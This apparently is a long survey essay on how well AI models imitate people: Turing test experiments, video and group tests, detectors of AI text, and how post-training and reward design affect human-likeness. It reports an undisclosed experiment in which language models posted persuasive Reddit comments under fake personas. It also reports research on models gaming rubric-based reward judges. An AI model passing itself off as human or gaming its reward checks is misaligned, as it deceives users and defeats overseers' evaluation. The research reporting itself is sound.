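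Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a newer test in Finnish. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because models see much less Finnish than English in training and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In May 2026, 36 people each questioned another participant and the model, asking at least three questions per game with no time limit. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

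The researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt, rather than writing a persona themselves. The model proposed a Finn between 18 and 35 who writes quickly on a phone, hesitates, forgets details and avoids lists and balanced arguments. This weakens Bergen's suggestion that models can't work out what would make them seem human. The researchers added only that each answer should be about as long as the human's, which removed one clue that judges might have used.

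At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had said in advance that the model would pass if accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance, so it passed. But with 33 clear verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 69%, and the study included no weak program like ELIZA to show what the judges could detect.

The judges' mistakes are better evidence than the final score. Sixteen judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer in 23 assessments, of which two were right, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. Language had been the most reliable clue in earlier imitation games between people, where an outsider poses as a member of a group. The Finnish judges wrongly thought the model couldn't fake colloquial language.

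### The GPT-4-Turbo result

Not every three-party test has had this result. In one experiment, researchers followed Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as they could. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, played against a person without a time limit, and the researchers also ran Turing's original man-and-woman game as a benchmark. All but one of the participants identified the machine. The researchers concluded that claims about machines passing the test were unsupported because earlier experiments had not followed Turing's instructions faithfully.

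The two sets of experiments differ in the model, the time, the judges and the instructions. Jones and Bergen's results show roughly how much each of these matters on its own:

| What changes | Comparison | Judges right |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | GPT-4.5 with persona, then without | 27% → 64% |
| Judges | LLaMa-3.1 with persona: paid participants, then students | 35% → 55% |
| Model | without persona: GPT-4.5, then GPT-4o | 64% → 79% |
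| Time | LLaMa-3.1 with persona, paid participants: 5 minutes, then 15 | 35% → 44% |

Instructions affect the result most, and time affects it least. The Finnish judges also had unlimited time and did no better than chance, so removing the time limit is probably not the main reason GPT-4-Turbo failed.

The results are much closer when the unfavourable conditions are combined. Students who faced GPT-4o without a persona were right in 45 of 54 games, or 83%, after only five minutes. Jones and Bergen note that earlier three-party tests with older models had detection rates above 90%. An older model, and perhaps weaker instructions for playing its part, would explain most of the gap between 83% and the near-perfect detection of GPT-4-Turbo, and extra time could explain some of the rest.

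The man-and-woman benchmark doesn't change this. In that game the machine only has to do as well as the man, so if men fooled judges 30% of the time, 30% would be enough. GPT-4-Turbo fooled one person and would have failed under almost any benchmark. GPT-4.5 with its persona was picked over the real person in 73% of games, and would have passed under almost any benchmark if that win rate carried over to Turing's exact set-up. Playing the stricter game with a recent model and a persona prompt would settle the question.

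### What passing shows

A win rate near 50% shows that the machine can take a stranger's place in a short typed conversation without the other person noticing, which Jones and Bergen call substitutability. This matters in practice because the judges knew that one of the two witnesses was a program, while people dealing with strangers online aren't expecting a machine or trying to catch one.

A machine can pass a Turing test even if its messages differ from a person's. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separate two reasons why judges may fail. Either the text contains no clue to its origin, or it contains clues that the judges miss. They collected short answers that people and GPT models wrote to questions about stories, and asked more than 3,800 people to tell the two apart. People found GPT-5's answers harder to recognise than GPT-4's. But a simple statistical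 model that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 92% accuracy, and GPT-5 was a much better judge than the people were, so the answers did contain clues that people missed. The study used single written answers rather than conversations in which a model played a character, so its figures don't carry over directly to the Turing test.

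A pass also doesn't show much about breadth. Four replies can cover the witness's weekend and favourite food, and judges rarely tried anything harder. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Sharing a campus seems to help judges a little, since the students did better than the paid participants in nearly every comparison. Most students still picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student, though. Expert judges, or judges with money at stake and practice with feedback, might do better still. In the 2023 online game, people who had played more often and knew more about language models were more accurate, but the later experiments found no consistent benefit from knowing about them.

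These strangers had no shared past to ask about. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) made the game harder by having a program imitate one of the researchers in front of that person's friends and colleagues. The program drew on ten years of the researcher's private messages. Judges picked the real researcher over the program in 13 of 20 rounds. When the program competed against a friend who was also imitating the researcher, judges picked the program in 7 of 10 rounds. With so few rounds, both results are compatible with guessing.

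The rules also protected the imitators. Players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and could lose the prize for asking unrelated personal questions. The researchers wanted to prevent questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", since the answer would immediately reveal the imitator.

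## Imitating people beyond a short chat

People do much more than type messages to strangers. They describe photographs, interrupt one another on video calls, fill in questionnaires and argue for years on the same website. Researchers have begun to test machines on these activities too.

### Six tasks

One large study of this kind, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. The three language tasks were writing a caption for a photograph, naming a word that goes with another, and holding a conversation. The three vision tasks were naming the main colour of a picture, listing three things in it, and looking at it while an eye tracker recorded where the eyes went.

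The researchers then ran 72,191 tests, with 1,916 people and ten AI programs as judges. A judge saw one answer at a time and said whether a person or a machine had produced it. Half the answers came from people. The table gives the results for human judges:

| Task | Human answers recognised | AI answers recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Word associations | 58% | 47% | 53% |
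| Conversations | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Objects in a picture | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 57% |

The average is the useful figure because a judge who calls every answer human scores 50%, the same as guessing. Human judges scored only slightly above 50% on every task.

Many of the AI systems were old. Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) posted the first version of the paper in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and the study still includes programs from before then. One of the simplest, which calculates a picture's main colour, fooled the judges 34% of the time. GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, attempted all six tasks without special training, and the judges' average against it ranged from 44% to 56%.

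However, nobody can tell much about someone from a single answer, such as "butter" in response to "bread". The judges of the eye movements probably lacked the skill to tell good imitations from bad ones. When the researchers laid the same eye movements over different pictures, judges did no better than guessing, although they noticed a gaze fixed on one random point 82% of the time.

The conversations had 24 messages, and the judges read them without taking part. In a separate experiment, the researchers let each judge question a person and GPT-3.5 through a phone app. The judges identified the machine every time, even when the people were trying to pass as machines. GPT-3.5 sometimes revealed that it was an AI when it refused a question. The researchers also tested a Llama 3 model with its safeguards disabled. In 188 games, 28 judges made some mistakes, but they did better the longer they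 talked.

Jones and Bergen found no such gain within their fifteen-minute games, perhaps because the judges used the extra messages for more small talk.

Expertise helped a little. A group of 33 AI experts recognised AI answers more often than other judges did, but were no better at recognising human ones. Telling judges after each answer whether they had been right barely helped. On eye movements, their average accuracy rose from 57.5% to 62%, a difference that chance could explain.

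### Imitation and ability

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system's ability to imitate people is almost uncorrelated with its scores on standard tests. Their example is a photograph of a dog so well hidden that people take it for a wolf. A system that correctly answers "dog" imitates people less well than one that answers "wolf". The wrong sum in Turing's sample conversation is likewise an incorrect answer that imitates people well.

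The evidence for the conclusion comes only from captioning, the one task where the researchers compared imitation with standard scores. They used BLEU and CIDEr, which measure how much of a caption's wording also appears in captions people wrote for the same picture. The GIT system scored higher than BLIP, but judges took BLIP's captions for human more often.

With nine captioning systems, even a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.66 to 0.66. The finding therefore rules out a close match between the two abilities, but not a moderate one.

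### AI judges

The AI judges, simple programs called support vector machines, usually beat the human ones. The researchers first turned each answer into a list of numbers (4,096 for a caption), so that similar answers got similar numbers. The program then looked for the boundary that best separated the human answers from the AI ones.

| Task | Human answers recognised | AI answers recognised | People's average | Program's average |
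|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 72% | 83% | 57% | 78% |
| Conversations | 65% | 67% | 57% | 66% |
| Objects in a picture | 90% | 72% | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements | 79% | 80% | 57% | 80% |

The program also did much better than people on word associations, but worse on colours. On conversations, it reached its 66% from single sentences, while people could read the whole exchange.

Blenderbot, a chatbot from Meta, was the hardest machine for people to recognise in conversation but the easiest for the program to recognise. When two copies of it talked to each other, judges called them human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for two real people.

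Most of the program's advantage on captions came from practice, because it had learned from thousands of labelled answers and the people had seen none. When the researchers trained it on only 40 captions, the same number people had received feedback on, people did better than the program. The program kept its lead on word associations, objects and eye movements, and roughly tied with people on conversations.

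*AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, October 2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. Researchers asked seven chatbots to tell people from AI, and the chatbots caught only three AI participants in 98 tests, while random guessing would have caught about 49.

Both results can hold, because a chatbot that nearly always answers "human" will catch hardly any machines. If it calls 97% of participants human, whether they are people or machines, it catches about three machines in 98 and recognises 97% of the people, so its average accuracy is 50%. Catching three in 98 therefore shows a strong bias towards answering "human", which a program trained on labelled examples of both kinds doesn't have.

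The chatbots also had to judge without training. When Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT judge this way, it did nearly ten percentage points worse than people on captions and did poorly on conversations. After seeing one labelled conversation, it recognised 59% of the people and 56% of the machines. But chatbots aren't always poor judges, because ChatGPT beat people on all three vision tasks without any examples.

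In another study, described in Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, 70 people told human texts from AI ones more reliably than seven language models did. But in Zhao and colleagues' test with short written answers, GPT-5 was a much better judge than people.

A fairer comparison would stop judges from calling everyone human. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) does this by showing a language model two transcripts, one of a conversation with a person and one with a machine, and asking which is which. Its 557 pairs of transcripts come from Jones and Bergen's three-party games.

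### Groups

In a group, a machine has to choose when to speak as well as what to say. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into online chat rooms, four to a room. The participants talked for three minutes with no set topic, and then both people and models had to identify the humans in the room.

People were 72% accurate at identifying the humans, and the machines were 47% accurate. Di Maio and colleagues write that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans and nobody else. Guessing would then give 12.5%. The machines' 47% is hard to reconcile with this rule, because the machines called far too many participants human. If the researchers scored each participant separately, guessing would give 50%, slightly better than the machines did.

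People's other scores are easier to interpret. They found 66% of the humans, but half of the participants they named as human were machines.

The machines were easy to tell from people in some ways. Their messages were more than three times as long as people's, which averaged 5.3 words, and each machine sent about 3.5 times as many. People made roughly twice as many spelling mistakes. The models were also small and free for anyone to download, the largest having about 20 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how a leading model would do in a group.

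### Video calls

On a video call, a machine has to see, listen and control a face and a voice at once. Moravec thought this would be much harder for machines than abstract thought. Tavus, a San Francisco company that makes AI video characters, announced on 1 October 2026 that 48% of people who had a one-minute video call with its Griffin model believed they had talked to a real person.

张 (2026) reports in *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, published in China's Science and Technology Daily, that 26 of the test's 54 participants took Griffin-Lite, a smaller version of the model, for a person. Only 2.4% had done so with the company's previous system.

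Earlier systems used a chain of programs. One turned speech into text, another wrote a reply, a third spoke it and a fourth animated the face. Each step added delay, and the chain lost the speaker's tone of voice. In Griffin, one program continuously processes the other person's audio and video and decides several times a second whether to speak, agree, interrupt or wait. Another generates the voice and the moving image, starting from a single photograph. Griffin's reactions are still slower than a person's.

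The jump from 2.4% to 48% is too large to be luck, but Tavus ran the test itself, and calling the result a pass is generous. With 54 participants, the true rate could be from about 35% to 61%. It should also be compared with the rate for real people on the same kind of call. In the two-party text tests, judges called real people human about two-thirds of the time, and that figure might be higher on video, where people have had little reason to doubt a face. The calls also lasted only one minute, a fifth of the time judges got in the text tests.

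Tavus has given only a few trusted testers access to its model because it considers the model too easy to mistake for a person. It is also working on a feature that would force the model to disclose that it is an AI.

### How people reach an answer

Suppose two people play a game in which they draw cards from four decks, some of which lose money in the long run. One leaves a deck whenever it costs her money, while the other tries the decks in a fixed order. They finish with the same amount, but anyone who watched them play could tell them apart.

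Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, used this idea in what they call a Process Turing Test. They gave 30 short tasks, mostly from psychology, to 97 people and three AI agents (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5), which made 50 runs each. The agents used the same web pages as the people, looking at screenshots and choosing where to click. For each task, the researchers recorded a result, such as the score, and several features of how the participant worked, such as how often they changed their choice after a loss.

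On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' results didn't differ significantly from people's. The researchers trained a program to separate people from agents on these tasks and measured how often it rated a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent. It did so 55% of the time when it used only the results, compared with 50% for guessing, and 88% of the time when it used the way participants worked.

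The difference appeared even in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. People and agents picked the right pictures equally well but clicked on them in a different order. A company that tests a new website with such agents would learn whether its customers can complete a purchase, but would be misled about how they do it.

Three of the four researchers work for the company Proof of Human, which has an obvious interest in such tests. The test also used a kind of evidence that judges in a chat never see, so it doesn't contradict the results of text-only Turing tests.

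Some philosophers and psychologists care about the process for another reason. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) argues that intelligence consists in the process, so a system trained only to match what people produce might come close to human intelligence without achieving it. Turing, by contrast, judged a machine only by its replies. Mathematicians checking a proof also look only at the result, since how a machine found the proof doesn't affect whether it is valid.

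### Standing in for people

Some researchers would like to use language models instead of people in surveys and experiments, because people are slow and expensive. For this, a model's answers must match the range of answers people give, as well as being able to fool a judge. If half of a population answers "yes" to a question and half "no", a model that always answers "yes" gives a plausible human reply every time but misrepresents the population.

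The Mainz researchers found that the seven models described themselves as more conscientious, more agreeable and more emotionally stable than the 70 people did. The models had probably learned to do this from the training that makes them pleasant assistants, though they may also have learned it from people who describe themselves kindly. Anyone who used the models' answers to estimate what people are like would get too flattering a picture.

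Earlier work tried to match the answers of particular groups. In 2024 the political scientist James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer survey questions as Americans of a given age, race, party and so on, rating how warmly they felt towards various groups. On average, its answers were close to real people's, but they varied less, and they changed with the wording of the prompt and the month in which the researchers ran it.

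A model can do better if it knows more about the person. Also in 2024, Joon Sung Park of Stanford and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then had to answer survey questions as that person would. It chose the person's answer about 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answers only about 81% of the time, so the model matched their answers about 85% as often as they did themselves. Imitating someone is easier with a survey's fixed options than in conversation with the person's friends, as in Wellyanto and colleagues' game.

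Another approach is to train a model directly on what people do. Centaur, a 2025 model built on Llama 3.1, learned from over ten million choices that people had made in more than 160 psychology experiments. Rmus and colleagues tested how closely it followed people on three of their tasks. For each feature of the way participants worked, they took the difference between the model's average and people's, and divided it by the spread among participants. They also trained models of their own. The table gives the typical distance, with 0 meaning that the averages are the same:

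| Model | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 |
| GPT-5 | 1.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 |
| Centaur | 0.44 |
| Trained on people's choices in the same task | 0.40 |
| Trained on the features as well, in the same task | 0.22 |
| Trained on people's choices in a different task | 0.62 |
| Trained on the features as well, in a different task | 0.66 |

The training on features added a penalty whenever the model behaved differently from people. For example, if people switched decks after 60% of their losses, with a spread of 20 percentage points, and the model switched after 90%, the gap would be 1.5 spreads and the penalty would be 1.5 squared, or 2.25. This training halved the distance between the model and people on the task the model had practised, but gave no advantage on a new task.

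A program that separates people from machines also classified 44% of Centaur's runs as human, compared with at most 20% for the three agents. So training on human behaviour helps a good deal, but to get the closest match, the researchers had to know in advance which features of human behaviour mattered and measure them for every task. Nobody has a list of such features for human behaviour in general.

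### Undisclosed AI online

The people in the most realistic test of imitation did not know it was happening. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments there written by language models, using accounts that looked like those of ordinary users.

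Some accounts falsely claimed relevant experience, such as being a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. In one version of the experiment, a second model guessed a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to them. The researchers read the comments before posting them.

In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human comments. They also wrote that no user had raised concerns that AI might be behind the accounts. The forum's moderators, whose rules forbid undisclosed AI comments, made the experiment public in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

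The experiment lasted months and reached people who cared about the subject, unlike a five-minute game with paid strangers. But the forum's users weren't looking for machines, and each of them usually saw one comment and had little chance to question its author. Deltas also measure persuasion, and a comment can persuade someone because its argument is good, whoever wrote it. Reddit did better than its users at finding the accounts, and its chief legal officer said the company had detected many of them.

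Passing the comments off as human may itself have made them more effective. In *A moral Turing test*, published by Google DeepMind, participants judged written justifications for moral choices. They could tell AI justifications from human ones more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time. They were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had.

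People also often miss bots when they are looking for them. 김 (2026) reports in a Korean newspaper article, *“SNS AI 봇, 친근할수록 더 못 알아본다”…탐지율 38% 불과*, that the security company Surfshark showed social media comments to 1,722 people, who spotted only about 40% of the ones AI had written. Friendly comments were harder to spot than hostile ones. In *Human or Not?*, an online game from 2023 that Di Maio and colleagues describe, more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when their partner was a bot.

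Software is much better at detecting AI text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detection programs on a large collection of human and AI writing. The best, Pangram, almost never mistook one for the other. It mostly held up on passages of under 50 words and on AI text altered by tools meant to make it look human. It was the only program that could catch AI text reliably while wrongly flagging at most 0.5% of human writing.

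Even a false-positive rate of 0.5% can be a problem where AI text is rare. Suppose machines wrote 100 of the 10,000 comments on a website and the program catches all of them. It also wrongly flags about 50 of the 9,900 comments that people wrote, so a third of its flags are wrong. If machines wrote 1,000 of the comments, it would still wrongly flag about 45, but fewer than one flag in twenty would be wrong.

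Like Zhao and colleagues' statistical model, these detectors pick up differences that most readers miss.

### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Because the two had to agree on what would count as passing, they wrote detailed terms, which are much stricter than those of the experiments so far:

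1. Three judges each interview four candidates by text message, for two hours per candidate. One candidate is the machine and the other three are people.
2. Each judge says whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from least to most human.
3. The machine must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
4. Its median rank must also be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

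A machine indistinguishable from a person could still fail. If the judges ranked the candidates at random and each named the lowest-ranked one as the machine, the machine would meet both conditions about 56% of the time. With only three judges, a single pass or fail would be unreliable, and weaker evidence than Jones and Bergen's hundreds of games.

The interview's length makes the terms difficult. In the fifteen-minute games, a judge typically got about eleven messages from each witness. At that pace, a judge would get about 88 in a two-hour interview and four in a five-minute game. With the earlier illustrative divergence of 0.01 per message, the limit on an ideal judge's accuracy about one partner rises from 57% after four messages to 83% after 88. A judge with two hours can also ask the same question at the beginning and the end, or teach the candidate a game and see how it learns.

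Kapor bet against the machine because he thought people learn mainly from experience, while Kurzweil expected machines to acquire knowledge from books and other text. Kurzweil has turned out to be right about short chats, since questions about human experiences did little to expose the models in Jones and Bergen's three-party games.

Kurzweil has until the end of 2029 to win his bet. The Finnish games, which lasted up to 100 minutes, are closer to its terms than the five-minute ones, though each judge had only one person to compare with the machine. Segersven and Henttonen also recorded 178 verdicts during the games, of which 66 were right, 70 were wrong and 42 were undecided, so the judges did no better than chance at that stage either. But they were ordinary participants, and Kapor would presumably want judges who had practised.

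## Whether training for one skill carries over to the other

Models that pass as human in short chats and models that prove theorems start with the same pretraining on human text. Training for correct and helpful answers can then make a model write less like an ordinary person, who makes mistakes and has bad moods, and more like a patient, tidy assistant.

### Human-likeness before and after

A base model has had only pretraining, and post-training is everything developers do to it afterwards. Several developers release their models both before and after post-training, so researchers can measure what it changes.

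Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared the versions on Psych-201, a collection of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Each record describes a whole session in words, so a language model can read up to any point and predict what the participant did next. In one experiment, where people decide whether strings of letters are English words, a participant rejects "seaplane". A good model of people gives that response some probability, unlike a model that predicts only correct answers, which gives it almost none.

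Each model's score was the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to a participant's real response. Pretraining reduces the same kind of measure. The base model beat its post-trained counterpart in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues report the gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data. The average gap was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models extended to images. By the usual convention 0.2 is a small effect, but the gap has grown with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models meanwhile kept getting better at predicting people.

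Post-trained models guessed people's choices correctly less often than they did before post-training. Overconfidence about erratic human behavior can't fully explain this, because a model that had only become more certain would guess correctly as often as before.

Binz and colleagues also gave the models details such as each participant's age, gender and nationality, but this hardly changed the predictions. A persona prompt had doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in the three-party Turing test, but in that test the model only had to pass as a plausible stranger, not predict a specific person.

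Whether post-training helps a model predict people's decisions depends on the situation. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of several rounds, such as bargaining over a sum of money. The base model predicted the decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Post-trained models did better on the opening round of these games, and they were the better predictors by about four to one on single-round games and about two to one on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches a model how people think one should behave. That is a fair guide to an opening move, but a poor one once the other player has cheated and people start to retaliate.

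Most of the change may come from teaching the model to be an assistant rather than from teaching it mathematics. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) follows OLMo-2, a model whose developers released every training stage, and measures how far its random choices are from the probabilities they should follow. The total variation distance was 0.236 after pretraining, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences between answers and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with a verifier. The verifier stage, the one most like training a prover, added only 0.031 of the total rise of 0.206. But that stage came last, when the model may have had less accuracy left to lose.

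Base models also write more like people. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine models reply to social media posts in the style of real users, and trained a program to spot the models' replies. The program was least accurate on base models, but it was still right 70–80% of the time after the researchers' best adjustments. When the researchers chose the most human-looking of 20 candidate replies, the reply's meaning was less similar to what the real user had written.

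Post-training doesn't always have this effect. Centaur, the model trained on people's choices in experiments, improved at predicting people even on tasks it had never seen (d = 0.28). The effect depends on whether the training rewards the answers people give or better answers.

### The case that mathematics is special

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, admired the proof but doubted that the method would work in many other fields. The proof took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and it relied on Lean and on Mathlib, over two million lines of formal mathematics written by hundreds if not thousands of people. Medicine has nothing comparable to these tools. Marcus, like Zador, compared the result with Deep Blue's victory, which led to little outside chess.

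The point about the library is getting weaker, because models can now write such libraries themselves. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude agents wrote with very brief instructions from people. At 13 million lines, it is more than five times the size of Mathlib. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof probably exceed all the Lean code people have ever written. The lack of a checker in fields such as medicine is a more lasting obstacle.

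Kucharski objects to a broader claim, made by several start-ups, that machines able to master mathematical reasoning will master intelligence. Enlightenment thinkers had similar hopes for mathematical reasoning. Voltaire complained that French courts counted weak evidence as quarter or eighth proofs, so eight rumours could add up to a full proof. In the American Declaration of Independence, Benjamin Franklin changed Jefferson's "sacred and undeniable" truths to "self-evident" ones, as if human equality were an axiom. Abraham Lincoln later called equality a proposition, which Kucharski takes to mean that the nation still had to prove it.

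This shows that mathematics can't settle what is fair, but a machine good at proofs might still be good at discussing fairness. To imitate people, it needs only to know what they think is fair, which it can learn from what they write.

### The case for general models

The programs that write today's proofs are general language models, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. Aaronson made this point jokingly by crediting the Riemann proof to "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for such models that dates from 2021. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude had earlier tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Its attempt, which drew on decades of research by mathematicians, still raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Kucharski mentions an amateur who solved one of Erdős's problems using only a subscription to GPT-5.4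 Pro.

These cases show that broad knowledge from text helps with mathematics. They don't show that getting better at mathematics helps with anything else.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Marcus draws nearly the same line around testable tasks, as does Wei, whose rule is that tasks with easily verified solutions are easier to train for. Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how many tasks are testable.

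### Whether practice at mathematics helps elsewhere

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the base model Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions, and another learned through rewards for correct final answers. The table gives the average score on four tests of each kind:

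| Tests | Base model | Worked solutions | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning, such as science and coding | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Other tasks, such as following instructions | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Rewards for mathematics improved all three averages, while copying worked solutions more than halved the scores on tasks that need little reasoning.

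*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used problems from the same source and got a more mixed result. After training with rewards for mathematics, Qwen3-14B improved on eight of 14 tests outside mathematics and got worse on six, including instruction following. Google's Gemma 3 improved on four and got worse on ten. On eight of the tests, one model improved while the other got worse.

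The apparent gains also depend on how researchers measure the base model. On a planning test, the trained Qwen model scored about 65% in both studies, but Huan and colleagues measured the base model at 10.7% and Cheng and colleagues measured it at 54.3%. The gain was therefore 55 points in the first study and 12 in the second. The base model may have been able to plan but failed to give its answers in the expected form.

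Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by the strategies a model uses. Suppose a model calculates 50% of the time, tries cases 30% of the time and recalls a fact 20% of the time, and that training on mathematics rewards only calculating and trying cases. In an idealised version of their theory, training removes recall and scales up the other two in proportion, to 62.5% and 37.5%. The model's chance of choosing the right strategy then rises from 30% to 37.5% on a new task that needs trying cases, but falls from 20% to zero on one that needs recall.

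The researchers' samples of real answers partly fit this account. Over 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question.

Other studies disagree about whether training carries over to puzzles. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics raised a model's puzzle score from 9% to 24% but made it worse at coding. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), the largest models got worse at a logic puzzle as they trained on mathematics. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), skills transferred into mathematics more easily than out of it. Training on science, logic or puzzles improved mathematics, whereas training in other fields hardly affected logic and puzzles.

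None of these studies tested whether mathematical training helps a model pass as a person. The psychology experiments suggest it doesn't, since models trained to reason were slightly less like people than models trained to follow instructions. That fits the weak correlation in image captioning between how well models imitated people and how they scored on standard tests.

### Substitutes for a verifier

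Where a program can't check the answers, developers can use a rubric, a list of criteria like the ones examiners use to mark essays, and have a language model decide which criteria an answer meets. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that rubrics can also help where a program can check the final answer, because a correct answer may rest on bad reasoning.

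Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. In one version of the method, an essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a common error 0.9. The reward is the weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total weight. For example, if a parent asks about a child's fever, the criteria might be to say when to call a doctor (1.0), give a safe dose of a suitable medicine (0.7), suggest plenty of drinks (0.3) and avoid recommending aspirin (0.9). An answer that leaves out only the dose earns 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76.

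The best version of the method, in which the judge reads the rubric and gives one overall mark, scored up to 31% higher on a set of medical conversations than training with a judge that had no rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that this judge marks highly. A 7% gain on a multiple-choice science test is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have definite answers.

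Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model can learn to earn marks from this judge that stronger models would not give. GPT-4o-mini's marks rose sharply during training, while marks from a panel of three stronger models improved much less and then levelled off. Of the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit, the panel unanimously rejected 39% early in the medical training and 65% by the end. The judge often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or was merely on the right topic.

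With a stronger judge, the panel rejected only 15–21%. Even then, models that compared the answers without a rubric rated the ones from before training higher. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) tried the same approach on imitation in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained a model to write the next line of an everyday conversation, with a judge that rewarded it for matching the meaning and information of the real line. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the share of comparisons in which people preferred the model's line to the real one fell from 36.5% to zero. The model had learned to write long, over-friendly replies full of unnecessary detail.

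Gandhi and colleagues did much better without a judge, by training the model to give the real lines a high probability. People then preferred its lines 47% of the time, and nearly 50% when it had also learned to reason before replying. Recorded conversations therefore provide a kind of check on imitation, because anyone can calculate the probability a model gave each real reply. The check is informative only over many replies, and it can't settle whether a particular new reply is good.

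A judge can work if it is asked a better question. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the judge was a much larger model than the one being trained. It read a user's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one from the model in training, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely the trained model's reply was to be the real one. People later picked the trained model's chat replies over the real ones in 57% of comparisons, up from 49% before this training. On Reddit comments, they picked the model's in 50% of comparisons, no better than when it was trained with a reward for similarity to the real comment.

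Wang and colleagues gave no extra reward for ratings above 5, because early versions of the model had learned to seem more human than the real users. A prover needs no such limit because a proof can't be too valid. *OdysSim* (2026), a project that trains models to simulate people, ran into a different problem. When judges subtracted points for mistakes, the model could raise its score by writing short, generic replies with little to check.
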